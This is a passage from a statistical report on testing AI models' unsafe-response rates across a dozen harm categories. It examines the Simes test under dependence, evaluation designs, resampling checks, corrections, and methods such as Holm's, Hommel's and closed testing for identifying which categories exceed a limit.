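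For one-sided tests, the known result about the exact level applies only in the limit as the level approaches zero. Chi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed set of correlations, the ratio of the error to the level does not exceed 1 in this limit. At very small levels, two p-values are almost never small together unless their scores are nearly identical, so nearly every false alarm comes from a single p-value at or below *a*/*m*. Such false alarms have a total probability of at most *a*. Groups of nearly identical scores are an exception, but their correlations are positive, so the Simes guarantee holds within each group.

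Lyu and Wang strengthened this result by showing that, for a fixed number of tests, the ratio approaches 1 at a rate that doesn't depend on the correlations. The limit therefore applies even if an evaluator doesn't know the correlations. But neither result shows how small the level must be, so neither proves that the error is close to 5% at level 0.05.

*Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) bounds the error at every level, for any number of Gaussian tests with any correlations. The error is at most *e* ≈ 2.72 times the level for two-sided tests, which count both unusually high and unusually low scores as evidence, and at most 2*e* ≈ 5.44 times the level for one-sided tests.

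Wei's proof divides the share of p-values at or below a cutoff *t* by *t*, the share expected under the global null. The average of this ratio over all cutoffs up to *s* has an expected value of 1. For two-sided Gaussian tests, Wei proves that the probability that this average reaches *h* at any *s* up to 1 is at most 1/*h*. If Simes rejects at level *a*, the average must reach at least 1/(*ea*), so a rejection has probability at most *ea*. The bound for one-sided tests is twice as large because a two-sided p-value can be up to twice the one-sided p-value. Wei also verified the argument in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

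Wei's one-sided bound improves on Hommel's only when there are more than 128 tests. For 12 tests, Hommel's factor is 3.10 and Wei's is 5.44, so the best of these general bounds for a dozen harm categories with mixed correlations is Hommel's 15.5% at level 0.05. The Gaussian examples above exceed 5% by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the bound is probably high more because tighter bounds are hard to prove than because the actual risk is high. The Gaussian results are only a guide for harm categories, though, because counts that average five are noticeably skewed.

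### Two-sided tests

An evaluator would use two-sided tests to check whether a new model's unsafe rate is higher or lower than an earlier model's. Each p-value then depends only on the size of its score, so reversing the score's sign doesn't change it. With two Gaussian tests, reversing one score's sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one, so the Simes guarantee holds for every correlation. With three or more, sign changes can't always remove the negative correlations, and whether the guarantee holds in general is an open question.

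Positive regression dependence doesn't hold in general. Zhang considers three scores that always add up to zero, with a correlation of −1/2 between each pair. If the first score is near zero, the other two are nearly equal and opposite, so they are either both extreme or both ordinary. If the first p-value is 0.13, there is a 96% probability that at least one of the other two is 0.32 or more. If the first p-value is 0.62, this probability is only 85%. Positive regression dependence would require the probability to stay the same or rise as the first p-value rises.

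Yet the Simes test is valid for these three scores at level 0.05, as Zhang proved for any three two-sided Gaussian tests, whatever their correlations. The error can equal the level exactly when the scores are independent or some of them are identical apart from sign. Zhang handles correlations near those cases by hand, because a numerical check would have no margin there. He divides the remaining correlations into small cells and uses a computer to show that the error is at least about one in a million below 5% throughout each cell. The proof also covers an interval of levels around 0.05 that is less than a millionth wide, but not every lower level.

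Zhang has two kinds of result for larger numbers of tests. The first is that, for every fixed *m*, the guarantee holds for all correlations at every level below some cutoff. This is stronger than the limit for one-sided tests because the error is at most the level, not just close to it. The proof by contradiction supposes that the guarantee fails at levels arbitrarily close to zero, then groups scores that are nearly identical apart from sign into clusters. Differences within a cluster reduce the error, and so does correlation between well-separated scores. Zhang shows that these reductions outweigh everything that could increase the error.

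The second kind of result concerns large numbers of tests. If each score is correlated with at most a fixed number of others, then for any limit below 1, the guarantee holds at every significance level up to that limit once there are enough tests. These correlations can have any sign and strength. The guarantee also holds for independent blocks of tests with any correlations inside each block, provided the blocks grow very slowly as tests are added.

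Zhang gives no numerical values for the cutoffs in the first result or for the number of tests in the second. An evaluator with 12 categories therefore can't tell whether a level of 0.05 is small enough for the first result or whether 12 tests are enough for the second. Wei's bound does apply and limits the error to 13.6%, somewhat below Hommel's 15.5%. Wei leaves open whether the factor of *e* could be reduced to 1, which would establish the Simes guarantee for all two-sided Gaussian tests.

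The Simes guarantee covers only the global null, so it doesn't imply that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses the same cutoffs to pick out categories, keeps its false discovery rate at the intended level when some category nulls are false. Dobriban's *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (July 2026) disproves a long-standing conjecture that it does for two-sided Gaussian tests, with a counterexample in which the false discovery rate exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal 0.01. Lei's *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) shows that the worst ratio of the false discovery rate to the level grows without limit as the level falls, if the number of tests can grow too. The rate can exceed the level because rejecting a category that is above the limit loosens the cutoff for the others, and some patterns of dependence make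 this happen just when their p-values are moderately small.

### Conditions and guarantees

For the Simes test of the global null, the bounds at a nominal level of 5% are as follows.

| Dependence among the p-values | Guarantee at level *a* | Possible error at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent or identical | exactly *a* for uniform p-values | none above 5% |
| Positive regression dependence, including one-sided Gaussian tests with no negative correlations | at most *a* | none above 5% |
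| Negative dependence | at most *a* + 2*a*² + 6*a*³, for *a* up to 0.1 | at most 5.56% |
| One-sided Gaussian tests with no positive correlations | at most *a* plus about *a*²/2 at small levels | at most 5.15%; about 5.01% in the two-test example |
| One-sided Gaussian tests with mixed correlations | error divided by *a* is at most 1 in the limit of small *a* | at most 15.5% for 12 tests; 5.01% in the example with copied tests |
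| Two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations | at most *a* at small enough levels for each *m* | none above 5% for two or three tests; at most 13.6% for 12, with no known failure |
| Any dependence | at most *a* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) | up to 7.5% for two tests and 15.5% for 12 |

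## Finding the dependence in an evaluation and responding to it

An evaluator can usually tell from the design of an evaluation how the category p-values depend on one another. The data provide only a rough check, because unsafe responses are rare.

### Chance errors in one model's results

The dependence that matters for the Simes test is how the p-values would vary together if an evaluator tested the same model many times, each time with new prompts, responses and judgments. The model's true unsafe rates would stay fixed, and only the counts of unsafe responses would vary. The p-values are dependent if a high count in one category makes a high count in another more or less likely.

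Two harm categories can be correlated across models and still have independent p-values in a test of one model. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, hateful responses rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Extremist responses followed the same pattern, at 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6, so the correlation across the four models is 0.86. The two harms may well share causes in training. But if an evaluator tests GPT-5.4 with 500 prompts about hate and 500 different prompts about extremism, chance variation in one sample doesn't affect the other, and the p-values are independent. Conversely, two categories that are unrelated across models can have dependent p-values if both counts come from the same responses.

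A biased judge makes the p-values invalid but does not create dependence, because it errs in the same direction in every repetition. Judge errors cause dependence when they vary by chance and affect several categories at once. Suppose the evaluator estimates the judge's false positive rate from one set of human labels and uses that estimate to adjust the limit in all twelve categories. If the estimate is too low, all twelve p-values will be too small.

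### What each design implies

The table gives the likely dependence for common designs. The correlations are between the results for two categories whose unsafe rates are both 1%.

| Design | Likely dependence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each category | none | 0 |
| Every response graded for every category | mostly positive | −0.01 if the labels never coincide, 0.19 if a fifth do |
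| Some prompts filed under two categories | positive | up to 0.2 if the categories share a fifth of their prompts |
| Templates reused across categories | usually positive | up to 1 |
| Judge gives each response only one label | negative | −0.01 |
| Scores measured from the model's own average | negative | −0.09 for 12 categories |
| Two-sided comparison on shared prompts | outside positive regression dependence | any |

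Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation is an example of grading every response for every category. A separate grader for each of 20 categories reads the same final response in each conversation. If two categories have unsafe rates *p*ₐ and *p*_b, and a response is unsafe in both with probability *p*ₐ_b, the correlation between their counts is

(*p*ₐ_b − *p*ₐ*p*_b) / √(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) · *p*_b(1 − *p*_b)).

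OpenAI's definitions produce both negatively and positively correlated pairs of categories. Harassment excludes anything that counts as hate, so no response should carry both labels. A response that falsely claims to be working in the background probably often misrepresents the completed work too. Even if it always did, the correlation would be only 0.18, because GPT-5.4 made such claims in 8.3 of every 100,000 responses and misrepresented completed work in 259.1.

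The Simes guarantee probably holds for this design. When unsafe responses are rare, the numbers of responses with each combination of labels behave almost like independent Poisson counts. When more responses carry the weapons label, some of those carry other labels too. On average this can only raise the other counts, as positive regression dependence requires. The argument is approximate because the number of conversations is fixed, which also causes the correlation of −0.01.

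Categories can also overlap because they share prompts. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 628 prompts, each involving two to five harm categories, to test a method for making models safer. One example combines a privacy violation with financial fraud. If an evaluator files such prompts under both categories and counts an unsafe response in each, the two categories' results will have a correlation of 0.2 when 100 of the 500 prompts in each category are shared.

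Reused templates cause a more serious problem within each category, because requests built on one template can be as dependent as repeated responses to one prompt. Suppose an evaluator fills each of 50 random jailbreak templates with ten requests per category, and 1% of the possible templates always defeat the safeguards while the rest never do. All twelve categories then have identical counts, and the Simes test with binomial p-values has the same 40% false alarm rate as a single category. If each category had its own 50 templates, the false alarm rate would rise to 68%, even though the p-values would be independent. The evaluator therefore needs to compute p-values that treat the template as the unit before considering dependence between categories.

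When a judge must label each response either "safe" or with a single harm category, a response counted in one category cannot be counted in another. Chi and colleagues list counts of this kind among their examples of negative dependence. The correlation is tiny when unsafe responses are rare, since most responses go into none of the harm categories. The larger problem is that a response that breaks two policies counts against only one, which lowers the measured rate in the other.

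Centring has a stronger effect. To find where a model is unusually weak, an evaluator might subtract its average score from each category's score. A high result in one category then raises the average and lowers the other centred scores. With *m* categories of equal variance, the correlation between any two centred scores is −1/(*m* − 1), or −1/11 for twelve categories. If one category has 38 prompts or fewer and the other eleven have 500 each, noise from the small category dominates the average and makes the other eleven centred scores positively correlated. Centring also changes the claim being tested, because a model with an unsafe rate of 5% in every category has no category above its own average.

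Two-sided comparisons with an earlier model are independent if each category has its own prompts. If categories share prompts, the comparisons can violate positive regression dependence even when all the scores are positively correlated. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the Simes test twice at level 0.025, once on the one-sided p-values for "worse" and once on those for "better". If the scores are roughly Gaussian with no negative correlations, each test has a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, so the total is at most 5%. The two tests also show whether the model got worse or better.

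### Which designs could approach the worst case

The worst possible dependence gives a false alarm rate of 9.4% in this evaluation, but it requires high counts to occur in groups just large enough to trigger a rejection. Neither separate prompts nor single labels can produce this pattern, because the bound for negative dependence applies. Overlapping labels make counts rise together, and that kind of dependence is harmless.

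Templates are the most uncertain case. A template that defeats the safeguards for fraud might make the model more careful about self-harm, so some correlations would be positive and others negative. The worst-case bound is the only general guarantee for that mixture, although the known Gaussian examples exceed 5% only slightly.

An evaluation would probably come close to the worst case only if some rule made results in one category change those in another. Reviewers could create almost any pattern of dependence if they decided how strictly to recheck one category after seeing the counts in the rest. Wei shows how much this freedom matters by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to two two-sided tests, only one of which has a true null. If the other test's p-value can depend in any way on the p-value of the true null, the false discovery rate can reach 0.75 times the level. If the two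 scores must be jointly Gaussian, it can reach only about 0.625 times the level at small levels. A simple precaution is to finalise the labels in each category without looking at the others.

### Estimating the dependence by resampling

To check the dependence in the data, the evaluator resamples the largest units that were drawn independently. These are conversations if each one is graded for every category, templates if categories share them, and users if some users contributed several conversations. The check has five steps:

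1. Draw as many units as in the original data, at random and with replacement, keeping all of a unit's labels together.
2. Count the unsafe responses in each category, and repeat the draw several thousand times.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of categories across the repetitions.
4. Simulate sets of normal scores with these correlations, and convert each score into the count at the same percentile for a category exactly at the limit.
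5. Calculate the Simes p-value for each simulated set. The share at or below 0.05 estimates the false alarm rate.

Setting every category's rate at the limit is the cautious choice, because lower rates would only make rejections rarer. Two cases with known answers can help test the code. With 12 categories of 500 prompts each, the false alarm rate should be 2.3% if the counts are independent and 3.1% if they are identical.

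For simple counts, the evaluator can calculate the correlations directly. The clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* multiplies deviations from the average within each cluster, and the same idea works between categories. Let *D*ₐ be a unit's number of unsafe responses in category *a* minus the number expected from the category's overall rate. The estimated correlation between categories *a* and *b* is then

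Σ *D*ₐ*D*_b / √(Σ *D*ₐ² · Σ *D*_b²),

where each sum runs over all units.

The simulation can also replace the usual Simes cutoff. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* uses a similar method for signals from the layers of a neural network, which are far from independent. It compares each combined statistic with the values the same statistic takes on ordinary images, and adds one to the count so that no p-value is zero. A safety evaluator has no collection of models known to be exactly at the limit, so must use simulated data instead. If the categories are independent, using the simulation lowers the p-value in case A from 0.040 to 0.023, because it accounts for the counts being whole numbers. The result is reliable only if the estimated correlations are accurate.

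Estimates of the correlations between categories are often poor. Suppose two categories each have five unsafe responses among the same 500. If no response is unsafe in both categories, the estimated correlation is −0.01, and if one is, it is 0.19. With 12 categories, there are 66 correlations to estimate. Templates give even less information. With 50 templates, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14, and an evaluator would need nearly 500 templates to distinguish a correlation of −1/11 from zero.

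*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning evaluations, warns that resampling clusters underestimates the variance when there are few clusters, and that benchmarks often draw on only two to ten sources. With six equally large templates, resampling them underestimates the variance of a mean by a sixth on average.

The choice of unit also depends on the period the claim covers. Williams and colleagues took their GPT-5.4 conversations from a two-week window. In earlier deployments, they found that misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks under one model than between successive models. Conversations are a reasonable unit if the claim covers only those two weeks. If it covers future traffic, the unit is the week, because a change in how people use ChatGPT could affect many categories at once. Two weeks are far too few to estimate a correlation.

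The Simes error depends on how often small p-values occur together, which even perfect estimates of the correlations do not determine. For responses graded in every category, the evaluator can partly address this by simulating the observed combinations of labels instead of normal scores.

The check is best at revealing large surprises, such as a correlation of −0.3 in a design that should produce none. It can't detect the small excesses found in the Gaussian examples, because with 10,000 simulations the estimated false alarm rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Distinguishing 5.01% from 5% would take about 19 million simulations, but a difference that small wouldn't affect any decision.

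### Corrections and their costs

If the evaluator can't rule out harmful dependence, there are several ways to correct the test.

| Method | Dependence it allows | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | independent or positive regression | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Simes, corrected for negative dependence | the above, or negative | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Simes, multiplied by the harmonic sum | any | 0.123 | 0.071 |
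| Bonferroni | any | 0.159 | 0.023 |

For negative dependence, the evaluator tests at level 0.0454 instead of 0.05. Equivalently, the evaluator can keep the 0.05 level and replace a Simes p-value *p* of at most 0.1 with *p* + 2*p*² + 6*p*³. Both cases remain significant. With 500 prompts per category, the only cutoff that changes is the number of categories that must have ten or more unsafe responses, which rises from eight to nine. Because unsafe responses are counted in whole numbers, the error in this evaluation is already below 5%, so the correction is more useful for continuous scores.

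Multiplying the Simes p-value by a harmonic sum protects against any dependence. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) lists this version under Hommel's name, beside Bonferroni, as a conservative choice for general dependence. For 12 categories the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or 3.10, and neither case is significant after the multiplication. A single category then needs 14 unsafe responses instead of 13, and four categories need 12 each instead of 11.

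One extra unsafe response matters near the cutoff. In the earlier example with four categories at 2% and eight at zero, the harmonic correction lowers the power of the Simes test from 63% to 46%. Bonferroni, which also allows any dependence, has 60% power. The corrected Simes p-value can be smaller than Bonferroni's only if at least four categories have small p-values of similar size, as in case A. The correction factor also grows with the number of tests, reaching 5.19 for 100 tests. In simulations with 100 negatively dependent tests, Chi and colleagues found the harmonic version "not very competitive", while Simes with the milder correction did well.

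The harmonic sum is one way to protect the test against arbitrary dependence. Ramdas and colleagues describe a general method, called reshaping, that lets the evaluator choose in advance how many elevated categories the test should detect best. For example, a test that gives equal emphasis to one elevated category and to four rejects at level *a* if the smallest p-value is at most 0.5*a*/12 or the fourth smallest is at most 2.5*a*/12.

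A short calculation shows why this works. Give each category a weight of 1 if its p-value is at or below the lower cutoff, a weight of 1/4 if it is between the two cutoffs, and zero otherwise. Whenever the test rejects, the weights add up to at least 1. Under the global null, their expected total is at most

12 × (0.5*a*/12 + ¼ × 2*a*/12) = *a*,

so the test rejects with probability at most *a*, whatever the dependence. The p-values are 0.064 in case A and 0.046 in case B. Case A still falls short, but by much less than with the harmonic sum, and case B remains significant. With 500 prompts per category, 13 unsafe responses in one category are still enough for a rejection, as with Bonferroni, and so are 12 in each of four.

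With a dozen categories, dependence is therefore a weak reason to use the harmonic sum. If the design suggests independence or positive dependence, the ordinary Simes test is reasonable. If the evaluator can't defend that assumption, they can use Bonferroni, which loses about three percentage points of power in the example above. The evaluator must choose the test before seeing the counts, as with the choice between Simes and Fisher.

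### Cauchy and harmonic mean tests

Two newer tests have become popular because they seem to tolerate unknown dependence. Yaowu Liu and Jun Xie's 2020 Cauchy combination test converts each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − *p*)) and takes the average, *T*. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π. Daniel Wilson's 2019 method uses the harmonic mean of the p-values, *m*/(1/*p*₁ + … + 1/*p*ₘ). In both methods, a few very small p-values largely determine the result.

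Heavy-tailed combination tests have weaker guarantees than their popularity suggests. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) explains that existing proofs cover only the limit as the significance level approaches zero, and require that very small p-values rarely coincide. Gaussian scores meet this condition unless they are perfectly correlated. But under the same condition, the tests become equivalent to Bonferroni in the limit, so they gain no real power over it. They do have an advantage when the p-values are nearly identical, because Bonferroni still multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

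*On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) proves a stronger result for the harmonic mean. The test's error approaches the intended level regardless of how the small p-values depend on one another, and no other test in a broad class has this property. This result also concerns the limit, so it does not establish the error at the 5% level.

The harmonic mean is never larger than the Simes p-value. The *k* smallest p-values are all at or below *p*₍ₖ₎, so the sum of the reciprocals is at least *k*/*p*₍ₖ₎ and the harmonic mean is at most *m* × *p*₍ₖ₎/*k*. An evaluator who treats it as a p-value therefore rejects whenever Simes does and sometimes when it doesn't, so it can't be a safer choice when the dependence is in doubt. For 12 independent uniform p-values, its false alarm rate is between 6% and 7% at a nominal 5%. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024)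 notes that its threshold often needs a substantial correction, while the Cauchy test needs none under independence. The harmonic means are 0.038 in case A and 0.022 in case B, almost the same as the Simes p-values.

The Cauchy test has a worse problem with rare unsafe responses. Its p-values are 0.052 in case A and 0.027 in case B. But if one of the case A categories had one unsafe response instead of two, the p-value would rise to 0.11, because a p-value near 1 adds a large negative number to the test statistic. As with Stouffer's method, a single category with no unsafe responses makes rejection impossible, so the test has no power in the example with four categories at 2% and eight at zero. A later variant, the half-Cauchy test, removes the negative half of the distribution. *Evaluating the Cauchy Combination Test for Count Data* (2025), which studied a different kind of count, also advises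 caution when the p-values are independent or weakly dependent.

Approximate p-values are especially risky in these tests. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that a small absolute error can be large relative to the tiny probability being approximated. Using the normal approximation for the four elevated categories in case A would lower the harmonic mean from 0.038 to about 0.01. For a dozen harm categories, neither test has enough of an advantage over Simes or Bonferroni to justify replacing them.

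### Swapping the labels of two models

If the evaluator is comparing a new model with an earlier one on the same prompts, a randomisation test can allow for dependence between categories without estimating it. For each prompt, the evaluator records whether each model's response was unsafe in each category, then calculates the Simes p-value from one-sided McNemar tests. Next comes a coin toss for every prompt. If it lands heads, the evaluator swaps the two models' complete sets of labels for that prompt, and recalculates the Simes p-value once all the swaps are done. After 9,999 rounds, the final p-value is

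(1 + number of rounds with a Simes p-value at least as small as the original) / 10,000.

Each swap moves a response's labels in all categories together, so labels that coincide in the real data also coincide in every round. Suppose the new model gives eight unsafe responses to prompts that the earlier model answered safely, and the models agree on everything else. If all eight responses are unsafe in both weapons and violent crimes, each category has a p-value of 1/256 and the Simes p-value for 12 categories is 0.023. The randomisation test gives about 1/256, or 0.004, since a round matches the original result only if the earlier model is assigned the safe response on all eight prompts. If the eight weapons failures and the eight violent crime failures came from 16 different prompts, the Simes p-value would still be 0.023, but the probability of a match would be 1/65,536 because the two categories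 would provide separate evidence.

The closest published precedent is a sign-flip test by Williams and colleagues. They compared two methods of forecasting misbehaviour in nine categories, and calculated how often the average advantage would be at least as large if each category's difference were equally likely to have either sign. This was true of 24 of the 512 possible sign patterns, which gives a p-value of 0.047. They don't treat the result as confirmatory, because they had corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. Their test flips the sign of each category separately, so unlike swapping labels within prompts, it doesn't allow for a chance error that affects several categories at once.

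A judge with the same error rates for both models can't cause a false alarm in the label-swapping test, since its mistakes are equally likely to go against either model, but a judge that favours one model's style can. The guarantee against false alarms also covers only a narrow null hypothesis, that the two models would produce the same pattern of labels on each prompt. Equal unsafe rates in every category are not enough, because the new model might concentrate its failures in responses that break several policies at once while the earlier model spreads them out.

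The test doesn't show whether the model meets a fixed limit, and neither does any other comparison with an earlier model. If prompts share templates, the evaluator must swap all the labels from a template together. Six templates allow only 64 patterns of swaps, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/64, or about 0.016. With four templates the minimum is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the test can never reject at level 0.05.

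## Reporting one verdict or naming the categories

In case A, where four of the twelve harm categories gave 11 unsafe responses each, the Simes test rejects the global null, so the evaluator can report that the model exceeds the limit in at least one category. The developer will want to know which ones. Identifying them takes a different procedure, and the report will list four categories or none depending on which procedure the evaluator picks.

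### Four reports on the same counts

| Report | Case A | Case B | Error it limits to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected tests | names four categories | names one | a false alarm in any given category |
| Holm | names none | names one | naming any category wrongly |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | names four | names one | the expected share of wrong names |
| Simes | at least one category is over the limit | the same | rejecting when no category is over the limit |

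The four reports agree on case B, where a single category has strong evidence against it. They differ on case A because its evidence consists of several moderate results.

If all twelve categories were exactly at the limit, the uncorrected report would wrongly name 0.37 of them on average.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers an average over many evaluations, so it allows some lists to be entirely wrong. An exercise in Hemerik shows that half or more of the names can be wrong in at most 10% of evaluations, because otherwise the expected share of wrong names would exceed 5%. The guarantee also covers only the whole list, so a regulator who picks weapons out of the four names has no assurance about weapons.

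A rejection by the Simes test does not justify naming every category with a p-value of at most 0.05. This two-step procedure limits false alarms only when all the categories are within the limit, which statisticians call weak control. Suppose one category has a true unsafe rate of 10% and the other eleven are exactly at the limit. The Simes test will reject almost every time, and the uncorrected tests will then wrongly name at least one of the eleven in 29% of evaluations. Hemerik gives the same warning about Fisher's "least significant difference" method, which follows a global test with uncorrected comparisons between groups.

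### Naming categories with Holm's method

Holm's method has strong control, meaning that its family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however many categories are over the limit. In case A, the smallest p-value, 0.0132, is above 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so the method names no category. In case B, the smallest p-value, 0.0019, is below 0.0042, so the method names that category. The next p-value, 0.56, is above 0.05/11, so it names no others.

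The threshold loosens after each rejection, but the guarantee still holds. Suppose *N* categories are within the limit. By the Bonferroni argument, the probability that any of their p-values is at or below 0.05/*N* is at most 5%. Before the first mistaken rejection, Holm's method has removed only categories that really are over the limit, so at least *N* remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/*N*. A mistake therefore requires one of the *N* p-values to be at or below 0.05/*N*, so the probability of making any mistake is at most 5%.

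### Closed testing and Hommel's procedure

Closed testing, which Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel introduced in 1976, turns any global test into a method for naming categories. With the Simes test, it has four steps:

1. List every possible set of one or more categories. Twelve categories form 4,095 sets.
2. Apply the Simes test at level 0.05 to each set, using only the p-values in that set and replacing *m* with the set's size.
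3. Keep a rejection only if the test also rejects every larger set that contains this one.
4. Name a category if the rejection of the set containing it alone survives step 3. This requires the test to reject all 2,048 sets that include the category.

The proof uses the set of all categories that are truly within the limit. Nobody knows which set this is, but the procedure tests it along with all the others. If the test doesn't reject this set, step 3 prevents the procedure from rejecting any smaller set inside it, so the procedure can't wrongly name a category. The test rejects this set with probability at most 5%, so the family-wise error rate is also at most 5%.

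The Simes guarantee must therefore hold for this unknown set. If the twelve p-values are independent or positively regression dependent, any subset of them is too, so an evaluator who can defend either assumption for the global test can usually defend it here.

In case A, consider the set made up of one elevated category and the eight clean ones. Its smallest p-value is 0.0132 and its second smallest is 0.56, so its Simes p-value is

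9 × 0.0132 = 0.119.

The test doesn't reject this set, so the evaluator can't name the elevated category. The same is true of the other three. Even three clean categories would prevent the evaluator from naming a category, since 4 × 0.0132 is 0.053.

Gerhard Hommel found a shortcut in 1988 that avoids testing thousands of sets. Among sets of the same size, the one with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject. The evaluator therefore starts with all twelve categories and removes the one with the smallest p-value at each step until the Simes test no longer rejects. The evaluator then names every category whose p-value is at most 0.05/*h*, where *h* is the number of categories left in the set. In case A, the Simes p-value is 0.040 for all twelve categories, 0.049 for the eleven largest p-values and 0.066 for the ten largest. So *h* is 10 and the threshold is 0.005, only slightly higher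 than Bonferroni's 0.0042.

Hemerik proves that using Bonferroni instead of Simes in step 2 gives Holm's method. Hommel's procedure names every category that Holm's method names and sometimes more, but it requires the Simes guarantee, while Holm's method works under any dependence.

The extra power matters most in a follow-up study. Suppose the evaluator retests only the four elevated categories, with 500 new prompts in each, and again finds 11 unsafe responses in each. Each category's p-value is 0.0132. With Holm's method, the evaluator can name none of them, because 0.0132 is above the first threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. With Hommel's method, the evaluator can name all four, because the Simes p-value of every set of these categories is 0.0132, which is below 0.05. Using the first round to choose the four categories doesn't invalidate the second analysis, as long as that analysis uses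 only the new responses.

### Counting unsafe categories without naming them

In case A, closed testing can show that at least two of the four elevated categories exceed the limit, although it can't name any of them. Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari described how to obtain such bounds in 2011. For any group of categories, the evaluator finds the largest subset that closed testing doesn't reject. With 95% confidence, at most as many categories in the group as that subset contains are within the limit, and the rest exceed it.

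For the four elevated categories in case A, the calculation uses the unrounded p-value, 0.01324:

- Two elevated categories with the eight clean ones have a Simes p-value of 10 × 0.01324/2 = 0.066. The test doesn't reject this set, so any two of the four could be within the limit.
- Three elevated categories with the eight clean ones have a Simes p-value of 11 × 0.01324/3 = 0.049. The test rejects this set and every other set that contains three elevated categories, so no three of the four can all be within the limit.

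At most two of the four are therefore within the limit, and at least two exceed it.

The evaluator can be confident that at least two categories are over the limit without being able to name any of them, because one high count is much more likely to occur by chance than several. If the eight clean categories and one elevated category were independent and all exactly at the limit, at least one of the nine would reach 11 unsafe responses in 11% of evaluations, so any one of the four high counts could easily be due to chance. But if only one category were over the limit, at least three of the other eleven would have had to reach 11 by chance, which happens in about 0.04% of evaluations. The Simes p-value of 0.049 is much larger because it also accounts for other patterns of counts that would have led the test to reject.

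All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can choose a group of categories after seeing the data. If the four elevated categories are among AILuminate's five physical harms, the evaluator can report that at least two of those five harms exceed the limit. A developer can use that finding to decide which safety team should start work. The evaluator can also report that at least one of any three of the four elevated categories exceeds the limit.

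Holm's method never produces a bound like this. It is closed testing with Bonferroni tests, which use only the smallest p-value in a set to determine whether to reject it. Closed testing therefore can't reject a set without also naming a category in it, so the lower bound equals the number of named categories, which is zero in case A.

The number of effects shown to exist can be much larger than the number identified individually. Hemerik tested 4,088 genes for an association with vitamin B2 production in bacteria. Hommel's procedure identified 54 genes, but the same closed tests showed that at least 104 were associated, including at least 90 of the 100 with the smallest p-values. In his house-price example, the bounds added nothing to the list of names.

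### Testing for at least *k* unsafe categories

An evaluator who needs only the number of unsafe categories can test that number directly. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed the method for brain imaging, where researchers wanted to find locations active in at least a given number of mental tasks. Bogomolov describes a similar use in combining studies, where an effect that appears in at least two studies is more convincing than one that appears in a single study.

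To test whether at least *k* of *m* categories exceed the limit, the evaluator discards the *k* − 1 smallest p-values and applies the Simes test to the rest. If fewer than *k* categories exceed the limit, at least *m* − *k* + 1 are within it, and a Simes test on *m* − *k* + 1 of those would have a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The evaluator doesn't know which categories are within the limit, but the *m* − *k* + 1 largest p-values give a combined p-value at least as large as that test would, so the false alarm rate is still at most 5%.

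| Claim in case A | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one category over the limit | 12 × 0.01324/4 | 0.040 |
| At least two | 11 × 0.01324/3 | 0.049 |
| At least three | 10 × 0.01324/2 | 0.066 |
| At least four | 9 × 0.01324/1 | 0.119 |

The evaluator tests these claims in order and stops at the first p-value above 0.05, which gives a lower bound of two. No further correction is necessary. If exactly two categories are over the limit, the bound can be too high only if the test for "at least three" wrongly rejects, which has at most a 5% probability.

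The bound in case A has almost no margin. Correcting for negative dependence would raise the p-value for "at least two" from 0.049 to 0.054, although the uncorrected test is already somewhat conservative because the counts are whole numbers.

A simpler count can support a stronger claim if the categories are independent. Each category within the limit has at most a 3.1% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05, and case A has four such p-values. If only two categories were over the limit, at least two of the other ten must have had p-values that low by chance, which happens in at most 3.7% of evaluations. An evaluator who had chosen this test in advance could therefore claim at least three unsafe categories. The same test would not show any unsafe categories in case B, because when all twelve categories are at the limit, at least one has a p-value that low in 32% of evaluations.

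### From a global test to subgroups

Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification*, provide a useful precedent for moving from a global test to named groups. They compared 470 inactive American adults with 470 active ones, matched on age, sex, smoking, income and other characteristics. They tested whether inactivity shortened life in the whole sample and in six overlapping subgroups: women, men, smokers, non-smokers, and people with incomes above or below twice the poverty level.

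Their global test used the largest of the seven results, each measured in standard deviations, and rejected at level 0.05 if it reached 2.31. A Bonferroni correction would have required 2.45. Many people appear in several subgroups, so the seven results are correlated, and the researchers could use the lower threshold because they could calculate those correlations.

People weren't assigned to be inactive at random, so an unmeasured difference between the two groups could have distorted the results. The researchers checked whether their conclusions would hold under biases of various sizes. One analysis allowed an unmeasured factor to make one person's odds of being inactive up to 1.4 times those of another person with the same measured characteristics. The global test still rejected easily, with a largest result of 3.70, but the results for women (1.89) and for people with higher incomes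 (2.12) were below 2.31.

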